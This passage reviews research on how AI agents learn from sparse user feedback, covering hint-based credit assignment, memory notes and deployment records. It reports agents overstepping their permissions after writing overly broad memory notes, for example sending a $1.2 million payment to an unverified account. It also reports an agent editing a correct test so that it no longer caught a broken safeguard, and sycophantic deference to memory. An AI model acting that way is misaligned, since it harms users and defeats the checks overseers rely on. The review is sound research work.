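Finding the faulty step is more useful if the model also writes a better one. In Intervention Training (InT), a model compares its failed solution with a correct reference solution, finds its first error and writes a single replacement step. Yang and colleagues tested this on 334 mathematics problems that the model had failed in all of 128 tries. When the model continued from the faulty step, it got the right answer 0.07% of the time. Continuing from the replacement step raised this to 1.56%. Replacements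 written without the reference solution raised it only to 0.17%. Training on replacements written with the reference solution, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, improved the model by nearly 14% on a set of olympiad-level problems.

Most of the benefit thus depended on knowing what a right answer looked like. A user's correction can serve as the reference solution, but a thumbs-down without a comment doesn't show what the right answer was.

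### Hints at a single turn

A penalty makes an action less likely but doesn't determine what takes its place. Hints can do both. Suppose that just before step 39 the agent would push to main with probability 0.7, ask first with probability 0.2 and use a side branch with probability 0.1. If someone inserts the hint "the user has not asked for a push" at that point, the same model might ask first with probability 0.85 and push with probability 0.05. The model with the hint can then act as a teacher for the model without it. Training reduces

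Σ KL( π(· | history) ‖ π(· | history, hint) ),

where π gives the model's probabilities for the next token and KL measures how far the first set of probabilities is from the second. The sum covers only the tokens of the chosen turn, so the other 39 steps play no part in it. Afterwards, the agent should be more likely to ask first even without a hint.

*HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters where the hint is placed. After a failed attempt, the model reads the whole record, picks up to three turns that contributed to the failure and writes a hint for each. The table gives average success rates for a 4-billion-parameter model on AppWorld and on BFCL v3, a test of calling software functions over several turns.

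| Training | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 6.0% |
| GRPO, without hints | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| Hints applied to the whole episode | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Hint at one chosen turn | 36.3% | 16.5% |
| Hints at up to three chosen turns | 41.9% | 18.5% |

In another test, they moved the hint without changing its wording. On BFCL v3, the hint raised success by 2.7 points when placed at the start of a new attempt and by 8.7 points when placed just before the turn it concerned. On AppWorld, the gains were 0.4 and 2.2 points, respectively. This is good evidence that placement itself matters.

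In *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a judge model reads whatever follows each of the agent's turns, such as the user's reply or the output of a command, and scores the turn as good, bad or neutral. If the user's reply also contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns it into a short hint. Training combines both signals because most turns have scores but only a few have hints.

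The researchers tested it with language models playing a student who didn't want homework to look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. They counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first reply to suit the user in three sessions in a row. Learning from scores and hints together took 10.3 sessions on average, scores alone 14.1, and hints alone 29.7. Two systems that store lessons as text outside the model took 14.5 and 14.9.

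These numbers are encouraging for learning from a handful of reactions, but the simulated users explained what they wanted. A thumbs-down at the end of the date-parsing episode contains no correction to turn into a hint. OpenClaw-RL would treat it as a reaction to the agent's last turn and penalize the summary, and Deep TAMER would do the same if the user clicked quickly.

At least one company has used single-turn hints in a product. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes how the company trained its coding model. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, it gets a "Tool not found" error and continues, and one such error among hundreds of calls hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a reminder of the available tools at the faulty turn and, for that turn only, trains the model towards the probabilities it produces with the reminder. It also keeps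 the ordinary reward for the whole episode. Cursor used the same method for coding style and communication, which many user complaints would be about.

Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 is better than its predecessor but doesn't measure how much the hints contributed. The company also gave the new model harder tasks and 25 times as many synthetic ones, and any of these changes could explain the improvement. Nor does it report how often a hint went to the wrong turn. (It also trains on live users' responses, which is a separate process.)

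### When the judge guesses wrong

Rubrics, diagnoses and most of these hints share the weakness of replacing the user's reason with a model's guess about what was wrong with the episode. Zhang classes such guesses as proxies unless someone has checked them against what happens when the step is changed. If the model is confident but wrong, most of the penalty falls on a step that wasn't at fault, whereas uniform credit spreads the penalty thinly across all steps, so the errors can cancel out over many episodes.

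Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how the judge's mistakes are distributed. Suppose one of 40 steps is at fault and the total penalty is 1. Uniform credit puts 0.025 on each step. A judge that finds the right step 27% of the time, the rate at which FAULT agreed with the other model, puts 0.27 on the faulty step on average. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the other 39 steps, each of those gets 0.019, which is less than under uniform credit. So even a mediocre judge is a big improvement if its mistakes are random. But if it picks the rename whenever it is wrong, the rename gets 0.73 on average, so the agent learns to avoid renames more than pushes, and training on more episodes reinforces this error.

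Judges make one-sided mistakes. When Gandhi and colleagues used the agent's own model as the judge, it agreed with a stronger judge on 89.4% of verdicts. When the two disagreed, the agent's model was mostly too lenient. It passed 30.4% of the criteria that the stronger judge had failed, but failed only 1.3% of those the stronger judge had passed. GiGPO doesn't use a judge, but its errors are also one-sided, because the step it penalized most usually came several steps after the one the judge model had marked.

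A judge's mistakes about an individual user are very likely to repeat. If it goes by what most developers dislike, it will misinterpret every thumbs-down from a user who accepts pushes but hates long summaries, treating each one as another complaint about pushes.

In OpenClaw-RL, the judge writes several possible hints for a turn, and the system keeps the one that changes the model's likely wording least. When Wang and colleagues picked a hint at random instead, a larger model needed 16.1 sessions, compared with about 12.5 for the normal version and 15.8 with no hints. Random selection thus removed the whole benefit of the hints but did little further harm. Yeo and colleagues raised success on BFCL v3 from 41.9% to 48.6% by having a stronger model choose the turns and write the hints. Some of that gain may come from better hints rather than a better choice of turns.

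FAULT suggests that the penalty can be placed less precisely, because it improved the agent a great deal even though its heaviest penalty usually missed the step the judge chose. Perhaps many of the other penalized steps were real mistakes too. A variant that spread the penalty over all steps reached 77.6% on ALFWorld, compared with FAULT's 91.0%, but it also differed in other ways, so Zhu and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison.

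Better results also don't prove that the penalty was placed on the right step, a point Gandhi and colleagues make about their own method. In one of their tests, training with random rewards raised success on the normal AppWorld tasks from 69.4% to 74.0%, although those rewards contained no information about any step.

Several methods combine a guess about which step to penalize with something safer. *TRACER* (2026) trains agents to decide how much of each tool's output to keep. It divides one part of the penalty equally among the tools in use and bases a second part on a model's estimate of how much harm each decision did. Cursor keeps the reward for the whole episode alongside its hints, and FAULT limits the total penalty. Hedging like this seems sensible for a single thumbs-down, since there are no further episodes to average out a wrong guess.

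### What task checkers leave untested

Nearly all of these gains are in task completion. ALFWorld, WebShop, the coding benchmarks and the mathematics problems all have automatic checks, and most of the methods also train on them. Gandhi and colleagues did not train on the checks but used them to measure success. An agent could therefore get a perfect score on all of these benchmarks and still push to main without asking.

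A checker also helps correct a training method's mistakes in ways that a user can't. It scores the same work the same way every time, and it can score thousands of attempts. If the method penalizes the wrong step, the agent keeps failing, and later attempts may reveal the mistake. A user rates far fewer episodes and may stop using the product.

OpenClaw-RL comes closest to learning from users, but its simulated users followed simple rules. The simulated teaching assistant, for instance, rejected any grading shorter than 100 tokens. The users' complaints concerned the reply they had just read, so the system hardly had to search for the step they objected to. A harder test would give each simulated user a hidden objection to one step of a long, successful episode and allow only a thumbs-down at the end. Researchers could then count how many episodes each method needs to eliminate the objectionable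 step, and how many harmless behaviors it eliminates in the process.

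## Experiments on turning feedback into rules: too broad and too narrow

Even when a system has identified with certainty that the user objected to the push, it still has to decide where that lesson applies. Researchers can study this decision on its own by telling a language model in plain words what a user wants, then checking how it behaves where the feedback applies and where it doesn't. Models apply feedback too broadly in some cases and too narrowly in others.

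### Feedback in one sentence

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A model with a sentence like this in its prompt often followed it in unrelated requests too. Their remedy, C3PO, trains the model on three sets of prompts. If the user wants specific Python coding questions answered with code and no explanation, the sets look like this:

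- **In-scope prompts** call for the new behaviour, such as a request to write a basic queue in Python.
- **Near-scope prompts** resemble them but don't call for it, such as a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.
- **Out-of-scope prompts** have nothing to do with the feedback, such as a question about when the Haitian revolution began.

GPT-4 writes the in-scope and near-scope prompts, and the rest come from an existing collection. The model answers every prompt as usual, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Training minimizes

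L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ · L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ · L_SFT(near-scope).

The DPO term falls as the revised answer becomes more probable relative to the original one. The two SFT terms, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, fall as the model becomes more likely to repeat its original answers to the other prompts.

Stephan and colleagues tested this with 100 pieces of feedback on Mistral-7B, a small, long-outdated model. In the table, higher is better in the middle column and lower is better in the last.

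| Method | Follows feedback where it applies | Changes behaviour elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether the feedback applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on in-scope prompts only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Stephan and colleagues report that C3PO reduces over-generalization by 30% compared with prompting, and their table shows a larger drop from the plain prompt. Having the model reason about whether the feedback was relevant halved the unwanted changes, but it also made the model ignore the feedback more often where it did apply. This side effect was much smaller with C3PO.

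The method relies on GPT-4 to infer the feedback's scope from the user's sentence, and the researchers chose feedback that applied only in some contexts. Given "don't push without asking", GPT-4 could easily write a near-scope prompt such as "fix the test and push it to main". With only a thumbs-down, GPT-4 would have no sentence from which to infer the scope.

### The memory trap

Agents with memory notes have to decide how widely each note applies, and they often make the scope far too wide. Liang and colleagues call this the memory trap, in which a harmless interaction leaves a memory that causes harm in a later task. Their formal account adds a third set to sc(H), the situations in which a lesson is warranted, and sc(m), the situations covered by the note as written. The third set, sc_π(m), contains the situations in which agent π actually acts on the note.

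An unwarranted action happens in a situation x that is in sc_π(m) but not in sc(H). If x is in sc(m), the agent wrote too broad a note; otherwise, the agent read the note as broader than it was. A raw transcript of the original session records only what happened, so any unwarranted action based on it is a reading error.

A note can cause harm just by omitting a condition. Suppose an agent may act without asking only in one context, such as a routine clean-up. An agent that follows its note exactly makes no mistakes if the note records both the permission and the context, but if the context is missing, it wrongly acts without asking in every other situation. When 30% of its later tasks aren't routine clean-ups, it makes this mistake on 30% of its tasks.

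The experiment starts with one of 20 low-stakes chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asks for confirmation, a scripted user replies with one of six phrases like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finishes the chore and writes a note. It then gets a high-stakes task in a new session, where it has either its own note, the transcript of the chore, or no memory.

In 200 of the 300 test scenarios, something in the files gives the agent a reason to ask the user before it acts. In the other 100, the agent has nobody to ask, but an optional check would reveal the problem. A model judge gave the chores a median stakes rating of 2 out of 10 and the test scenarios a median of 9. Since the right behaviour in these scenarios doesn't depend on the memory, any increase in unsafe actions over the no-memory sessions comes from over-generalization.

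Notes raised the rate of unsafe actions from below 1% to between 66% and 81% for Sonnet 4.6, depending on the type of scenario, and to between 35% and 58% for Opus 4.7. Here are the rates for all five Claude models in the 100 coding scenarios where the agent should have asked:

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6% | 33.2% | 81.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.4% | 11.4% | 49.4% |
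| Sonnet 5 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 38.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Fable 5 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 5.0% |

The effect carried over from coding tasks to everyday life. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 had deleted some benchmark results and written a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". With that note, it later sent a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account in all ten attempts. Without the note, it raised the problem every time.

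### Does careful wording help?

Liang and colleagues also compared 599 permission notes with the instructions they were based on, using a five-level scale from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. A model judge rated 93.0% of the notes as broader than the instruction, by 2.05 levels on average. Notes were also too broad after the instruction "you should prioritize speed here", with only 32 of 575 limiting the priority to that task.

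The evidence that narrower notes are safer is weak. Notes in the three lower levels of the scale led to unsafe actions in 79.1% of episodes, compared with 86.0% for the broadest notes. GPT-5.6 wrote a standing rule in 15% of its permission notes, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, but its notes also increased unsafe actions. The researchers didn't assign the wording at random, so these results aren't a clean test of narrow notes, but they do show that a developer can't judge a note's safety by reading it.

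The paper proposes three remedies but tests none of them. Models could learn to record the task, the occasion and who gave the permission. The software around the agent could store a scope with each memory and ask the user before the agent takes an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. Models could also learn to treat preferences as evidence instead of instructions when the stakes are high.

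The percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents fail, because the sessions followed scripts, the stakes were simulated, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks outside the scope of the memory. The software also always loaded the note automatically, whereas a deployed agent may have hundreds of notes and retrieve only a few. All but one of the models came from the same company.

### When the memory comes from a complaint

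Liang and colleagues also tested complaints, which are closer to a thumbs-down than permission is. Users complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them, for example by hiding weaknesses that later made them fail an exam. The agent wrote a note about the complaint and then, in a new session, reviewed 40 arguments that two model judges had found sound. Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 1% of them without the notes and in 60% with them. In one case, it praised the reasoning in a sensible business argument without the note but called the argument a straw man with it.

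Notes from users who had asked for kindness after a painful event had the opposite effect. Sonnet 4.6 chose the user's poem over a better one in 55% of pairs, up from 21%.

Agents can also apply a learned procedure too broadly. In another experiment, agents spent ten sessions repairing tests that were out of date. They then faced a broken safeguard, such as a faulty permission check, and a correct test that caught the fault. In 82% of episodes, Sonnet 5 with its own notes changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 3% without memory. An agent could learn the same bad habit from a session the user liked, such as one in which it repaired a date-parsing test.

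*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure, *memory-induced sycophancy*, in which an agent defers to something the user once said or liked when the current task calls for other evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of factual questions correctly without memory, but only 56% to 63% with it, depending on which of seven memory systems it used. In three systems examined more closely, about 61% of all errors on the benchmark occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant memory, so better search would leave most of the errors in place.

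### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

In many memory systems, a model rewrites the agent's stored lessons after each new task to merge the old with the new. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that this can destroy useful lessons even when every example is correct.

In one experiment, GPT-5.4 built up lessons from the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without memory. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 100% to 52.6% by the tenth round. When it processed all the puzzles at once, accuracy stayed at 100% even after 50 rounds. More capable agents with full control over their own memory also declined after early gains. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% to 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, so it still gained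 something from its memory.

To find out which part of the process does the damage, the researchers changed what the model could see and do during an update:

| How the system updates its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites old lessons | 43.2% |
| Only adds lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons but doesn't rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only adds lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
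| Keeps the raw episodes and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that the influence of old lessons is more damaging than rewriting, although they describe rewriting as the most damaging single step. Forbidding rewriting gained 6.8 points, and hiding the old lessons gained another 20. If the same holds for ratings, a wrong guess about the first thumbs-down could distort how the agent interprets the second.

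Rewriting also tends to remove the conditions attached to a lesson. In a simulated household, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere interfered with tasks where the agent first had to clean the object. Similarly, "ask before pushing to a shared branch" could become "ask before pushing" after one rewrite and "ask first" after another. The experiments could detect this damage as a drop in accuracy because their tasks had correct answers, but a distorted note about a user's taste might go unnoticed for months.

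### One correction in the wrong place

A system can have a good average score even when it badly misapplies one of its rules. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that answers questions about 159 cancer trial records. Some questions need information that the records only imply, such as a drug's class. The system turns corrections into short programs that it can reuse for later questions.

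The researchers simulated corrections to 299 questions and tested the system on 1,201 others. Its average F1, a score that reflects both missing and wrong values, rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. The system wasn't just memorizing, because when the corrections came from only half of the trials, accuracy on the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%. On questions about dosing schedules, F1 rose from 21.0% to 93.1%.

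Of the 31 families of questions, ten improved by more than one point and 20 hardly changed. The other family, 17 questions about drugs that block the growth of blood vessels, fell from 100% to 5.9% because the system reused a rule from a neighbouring family. Those questions make up only 1.4% of the test set, so the failure barely changed the average. The system had validated its rules before storing them, but that evidently didn't show where else they would fail. Roy Choudhury and colleagues now regard expert approval of each rule as required, though they haven't measured how many bad rules experts would catch.

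### Lessons that stay too narrow

An agent can also learn a lesson so specific that it almost never helps. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave a model puzzles that called for the same strategy, its memory still worked on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. The lessons described the particular puzzles instead of the strategy. In the date-parsing case, an equivalent note would include the repository, the function and the test, but leave out that the user wants to see code before colleagues get it.

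*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) looks for the causes of such problems in how agents interpret a failed episode, decide what caused the failure and turn that explanation into a lesson. A single update could go wrong at several of these steps. Stronger models generally made fewer errors.

Project and file names are a poor guide to scope. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes an agent that had to check the statistics in a research paper. The agent retrieved a successful episode about the same paper and code, but that episode dealt with the paper's data collection. The agent followed the old example, skipped most of the arithmetic it should have checked, and scored 0.333. An agent could likewise retrieve a note filed under the date-parsing repository during a task that involves no push.

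DiscernMem, the system in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), instead stores conditions that describe the situations in which to use each memory. It draws these from all the occasions when the memory helped, and favors general relations, such as "a branch that other people use", over the names of particular objects and places, such as "main in the date-parsing repository". After a single episode, though, it has only one occasion to draw on, so it has to guess which details are incidental.

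### Preferences that agents remember but don't act on

Even a well-scoped note is useless if the agent ignores it. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of invented users. For each preference they asked a direct question, such as whether the user had any seasonal allergies, and separately set a task in which the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic. They then calculated

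utilization rate = (remembered and acted on) / (all remembered).

The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet given the whole history, acted on about two thirds of the preferences it remembered. GPT-4o-mini reached 16.3% without a memory system and 54.6% with Mem0. These are older models, and newer ones may well do better. The histories were also tidier than real ones, which probably made the task easier. The systems were least likely to act on health preferences, although forgetting an allergy is more dangerous than forgetting which films someone likes.

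To find out why Mem0 failed, the researchers took the 722 cases in which it remembered a preference but didn't act on it. They first gave the model the relevant part of the old conversation, which fixed 30.7% of the cases. Then they gave it a plain statement of the preference, which fixed another 53.0%. In the remaining 16.2%, the model still didn't follow the preference. A plain statement at the right moment was therefore enough in more than four fifths of the failures, which is a good reason to write "ask before pushing to a shared branch" instead of storing only the log.

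*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) likewise found that agents often retrieved a remembered rule without applying it, and that changing only how the system presented the rule closed most of the gap. The original tests used 20 scenarios each, so only large differences mean much. According to the paper, an agent that applies remembered rules unprompted will also apply outdated and mistaken ones. Getting agents to apply their notes more often could therefore make the memory trap worse.

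Specific wording may help agents follow a rule, but it also makes the rule apply to fewer situations. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) reports that coding agents followed precise rules more reliably than general guidance, and repeated none of the errors the rules addressed during 11 recorded sessions. The sample was small and had no comparison group.

Enforcing a rule outside the model is more reliable than depending on the model to follow it. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns a coding user's corrections into rules and, where possible, into automatic checks that can block a prohibited action. A check on the command that pushes code would work even if the agent failed to apply the rule. It would be hard to write a check for whether a summary was too long for a particular user on a particular occasion.

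### Learning a preference nobody has stated

In nearly all of these experiments, the user said what they wanted. *AdaMem* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and unstated preferences. Its agent had to learn what a user wanted it to remember from conversations with different people, such as a manager's final decisions or a colleague's technical conclusions. Every week the user asked ten questions and corrected the wrong answers. In one version the user also stated the preference, and in the other the agent had to infer it from the questions and corrections.

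When the user stated the preference, 56.8% of the agent's substantive changes to its rules moved towards that preference. When the agent had to infer it, only 37.1% moved towards it and 46.1% moved away. After ten weeks, the rules matched the true preferences 95.0% of the time when preferences were stated and 63.3% when they were inferred. The inferred rules therefore improved somewhat overall, but many individual updates made them worse. The agent in this test received ten questions a week with the correct answers, which provide far more information than one thumbs-down.

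The agent also often failed to follow good rules. With stated preferences, it left out only 20.1% of the irrelevant facts that its rules barred it from storing.

Agents are also poor at finding the rules that mislead them. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) planted bad rules in an agent's instructions and had a model revise the instructions after seeing a failure. When the failure came from the same category as a planted rule, the revision repaired at least half of that rule's damage in 44% of cases, compared with 16% for rules from other categories. In its diagnoses, the model never said that a rule was wrong. An agent with a mistaken note about pushes may therefore keep it through several complaints and blame something else each time.

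### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The evidence best supports keeping the original episode. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents that kept raw episodes did at least as well as agents that had to write lessons, and usually better. Liang and colleagues found that transcripts caused fewer unsafe actions than notes on most tasks, but the two were about equally harmful for Sonnet 4.6 on batches of decisions that someone had supposedly reviewed. The main drawback of keeping episodes is that an agent can't reread years of logs before every task. A short note with a link to the full episode would avoid this and let the agent reconsider its guess about the user's objection when more feedback arrives.

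Storing the occasion with the rule is the easiest addition, and TellOnce and DiscernMem both store some form of scope. The only evidence on whether this prevents over-generalization is indirect and not very encouraging, because agents went beyond notes that seemed narrow. As a stricter safeguard, TellOnce also bases every rule on the user's own words and doesn't turn feedback with unclear meaning or scope into an active rule. A thumbs-down without a comment would therefore produce no rule. This keeps the agent from learning the wrong lesson, but it might push again the next day.

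Another option is to keep several explanations with their probabilities. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, do something similar for the usefulness of each memory. Their system represents it as a Beta distribution, which keeps track of both the estimated success rate and the amount of evidence. Starting from no knowledge, one success in one try gives an average of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.24, while 97 successes in 100 tries give 0.96 and 0.02. A plain success rate would rank the single lucky success higher. To see how much memory i contributed, the system runs the task again without it:

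Aᵢ = R − R₋ᵢ,

where R is 1 if the task succeeds with all the retrieved memories and 0 if it fails, and R₋ᵢ is the result without memory i. The method improved performance on reasoning and programming tasks, where a program can check the result as often as necessary. Nobody can ask a user to rate the same episode five times with different notes switched off. Nor does the method keep rival explanations of one rating, so that idea remains untested here.

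Requiring repeated evidence would stop most hasty rules. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this to build profiles from social-media records. An explicit action, such as a like, counts for one point, and an implicit one, such as watching a video to the end, counts for half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points from explicit actions or 50 from implicit ones, and a short-term interest needs 3. By that standard, one thumbs-down isn't enough for even a temporary rule. A user who rated one episode a week would need at least 20 weeks to establish a lasting preference, even if every rating concerned the same thing. Jiang and colleagues chose the thresholds to suit their data and didn't test whether they make an agent behave better. A sensible threshold for agents would also be lower when mistakes do more harm, since a user shouldn't have to put up with 20 unrequested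 pushes before the agent starts asking first.

C3PO supports using near-scope cases in training, at least when the feedback is explicit. A similar test could screen notes before an agent saves them. The system would run a few simulated tasks with and without the note, some inside the intended scope and some just outside it, and reject the note if it changed the agent's behavior on the tasks outside. The memory-trap experiments work in essentially this way, but nobody appears to have tried it as a routine check. It might have caught the clinical rule that ruined 17 questions. The test can show whether the agent applies the note where the author intended, but not whether the note has the right objection.

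Expiry dates are mostly untested too. In the nearest evidence, Xiang and colleagues changed some users' preferences partway through. With Qwen3-8B and Mem0, 53% of answers were correct when the system retrieved only the new preference, but only 26% were correct when it retrieved both the old and new ones. Removing old notes should therefore help, and deleting lessons without rewriting the rest also helped in Zhang and colleagues' tests. But neither study deleted notes by date. Dates are a crude way to decide what to delete, since a dislike of surprise pushes may last for years and an objection to a push before a release may last an hour.

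Telling an agent to be careful with its memory has mixed results. Xiang and colleagues added an instruction to use memory only when appropriate. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the full conversation history in context, the instruction made it 31.6 points better at following current evidence that conflicted with a memory. But correct personalization fell by 13 to 21 points across the setups they tested. Asking the agent "Are you sure?" generally made results worse.

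### Three notes about the date-parsing episode

These notes are all possible responses to the thumbs-down, and the probabilities in Note C come from the worked example.

- **Note A.** "This user does not like the agent doing things without permission. Always ask first."
- **Note B.** "In the date-parsing repository, do not push to main after fixing a test."
- **Note C.** "3 March: thumbs-down without a comment after a 40-step test fix in the date-parsing repository (log attached). Reason unknown: unrequested push to main 0.38, renamed public function 0.25, new package 0.17, something else 0.20. For now, ask before pushing to a branch that other people use, unless the user has requested the push. Review after the next rating or comment, or on 3 June."

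A quick check on a few near-scope cases shows how they differ, assuming that the agent follows each note to the letter:

| Later situation | Note A | Note B | Note C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished fix in another shared repository | Asks | May push unasked | Asks |
| "Fix this test and push it to main", same repository | Asks again | Doesn't push | Pushes |
| Opening a file | Asks | Opens it | Opens it |
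| Renaming a public function | Asks | May rename it | May rename it |

Note A is too broad and presents a guess as a fact about the user. Its one advantage is that it would also prevent the rename and the new package, so it covers 0.80 of the probability instead of 0.38. However, the agent would have to ask a question before every harmless step.

Note B is precise enough for an agent to follow reliably, but it is both too narrow and too broad. It allows a push in the next repository and forbids one that the user has explicitly requested. It also doesn't record the other possible explanations for the first thumbs-down, so a second one after an episode with a rename and no push would look like a new complaint.

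Note C is the best of the three. Its rule does little harm if the guess is wrong, which matters when choosing between storing a rule and asking the user, and the record lets the agent revise its guess. The note could still fail if the agent treats every candidate on the list as a complaint and becomes wary of them all, or if a later rewrite keeps only "ask before pushing".

Note C also creates a risk when it works. The agent will ask before its next push, and the user may well answer "go ahead, no need to check with me". In the memory-trap experiments, replies like this led agents to write overly broad permission notes. The agent should record only that the user approved this push and doesn't need to be asked about similar ones in this repository. It should keep asking before other risky actions.

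## Records from deployed systems

Records of deployed products contain complaints that users chose to make, whereas in experiments researchers decide who complains, when and about what. There is no public data on why users rated agent episodes as they did, so the nearest evidence comes from coding agents, chatbots, a search engine and a tool that reviews research papers.

### How few people vote

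OpenAIReview is a public web tool that reads a research paper and returns a list of comments, each with the passage it concerns. Users can like or dislike each comment. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool produced 1,360 reviews with 27,587 comments. Users voted on 690 comments (2.5%), liking 407 and disliking 283. A typical review has about 20 comments, and users cast roughly one vote for every two reviews.

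Only 2.5% of comments received votes, so the surplus of likes that Nguyen and colleagues see as a good sign is weak evidence about the rest. The estimated share of good comments depends on κ, the probability that people vote on a bad comment divided by the probability that they vote on a good one. Nobody has measured κ for this tool. The votes imply that 59% of all comments were good if κ is 1, 81% if κ is 3, and 32% if κ is 1/3.

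Users could also mark a comment as resolved. They did this for 24% of the comments they liked and 41% of those they disliked. Many people apparently clicked "resolve" to dismiss a comment they disagreed with. A product that took every such click as a sign that the user had acted on the comment would count some disliked comments as successes.

### Why people disliked the comments

Each vote concerns one comment, so we don't have to search 40 steps for the cause. The reason for the vote is still unknown because users didn't have to give one. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model assign a likely reason to each of the 283 dislikes, and they checked a sample by hand.

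| Likely reason for the dislike | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The paper had no such problem | 109 | 38.5% |
| The comment was correct, but the author dismissed it | 63 | 22.3% |
| The problem was trivial | 49 | 17.3% |
| The comment demanded unreasonable detail | 43 | 15.2% |
| The software had misread the file | 18 | 6.4% |
| Unclear | 1 | 0.4% |

More than a fifth of the dislikes went to comments that the model considered correct. Manual checks found that some of these comments made only minor points, so the share of dislikes that went to valuable criticism is smaller. But a reviewing tool that learned to avoid everything people disliked would also fail to report real errors.

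The last row of the table is suspicious because the model assigned a reason to all but one of the 283 dislikes, although it had no statement from any of the users.

### Pushback in coding sessions

People who use coding agents can complain by typing, and they do so far more often than people vote. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The September 2026 version contains over 229,000 user messages and 2 million tool calls. A language model labelled each message as one of three kinds of pushback or as none:

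- In a **correction**, the user supplies missing information or a new direction, for example "you changed the wrong file".
- In a **rejection**, the user refuses or reverses the work without explaining what was wrong, for example "undo that".
- In a **failure report**, the user tells the agent that the result doesn't work, for example "the tests are failing".

In sessions with Claude Code, which make up about 69% of the data, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%.

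These messages can help explain a later rating because they usually come soon after whatever prompted them. The median turn lasts about 20 seconds, so the user is normally reacting to very little work. Only one turn in a thousand lasts longer than 55 minutes, so the 50-minute date-parsing job would be exceptional. A bare "no, that's wrong" after it would be hardly more informative than a thumbs-down.

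The timing of an interruption can indicate what the user objected to, even if the user types nothing. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish planning and move on to the work, although this action accounts for only 0.1% of all tool calls. Those users were most likely objecting to the plan, since the agent had not yet changed any code.

Pushback doesn't always mean the agent did something wrong, because the label for corrections also covers users who change their minds about what they want. A second language model rated whole sessions for success and gave 87.5% of them at least 50 points out of 100, so many sessions with repeated pushback apparently ended well.

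### Missing sessions and unreliable labels

The developers in SWE-chat chose to install the logging tool Entire and publish their sessions. They are early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. Developers who work on private company code may behave quite differently.

A more serious gap is that logs enter the dataset only when a user commits code, so it may miss sessions that the unhappiest users abandoned. The average success rating is 73.2, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were abandoned and deserved a zero, the true average would be 58.6.

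The labels are also imperfect. Two people who independently labelled 90 messages agreed on 88.9% of them. The model that labelled the full dataset matched the final human labels on 67 of 100 messages, or 79 when it only had to distinguish pushback from everything else. A more accurate model matched 74 and 83 but would have cost much more, because the labeller has to read all of the conversation that precedes each message.

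If 21% of the labels are wrong and all the errors go in one direction, the true pushback rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. Some of the errors surely cancel out, so "nearly half" may be close to the true rate. The division into corrections, rejections and failure reports is less trustworthy. Labeling errors don't affect the interruption rate, because the software records interruptions directly.

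### What users do with the code

A user who says nothing may still delete the agent's work. In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into users' commits. Wang and colleagues, whose list of 24 features appeared earlier, used code survival to train a *critic*, a model that reads an agent's work and predicts whether it will succeed. Their data comes from users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent.

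They divide each conversation into segments that start with a user's request and end when the agent says it has finished. The date-parsing episode is therefore one segment. Because ratings are noisy and tend to arrive late, they look for another measure of success.

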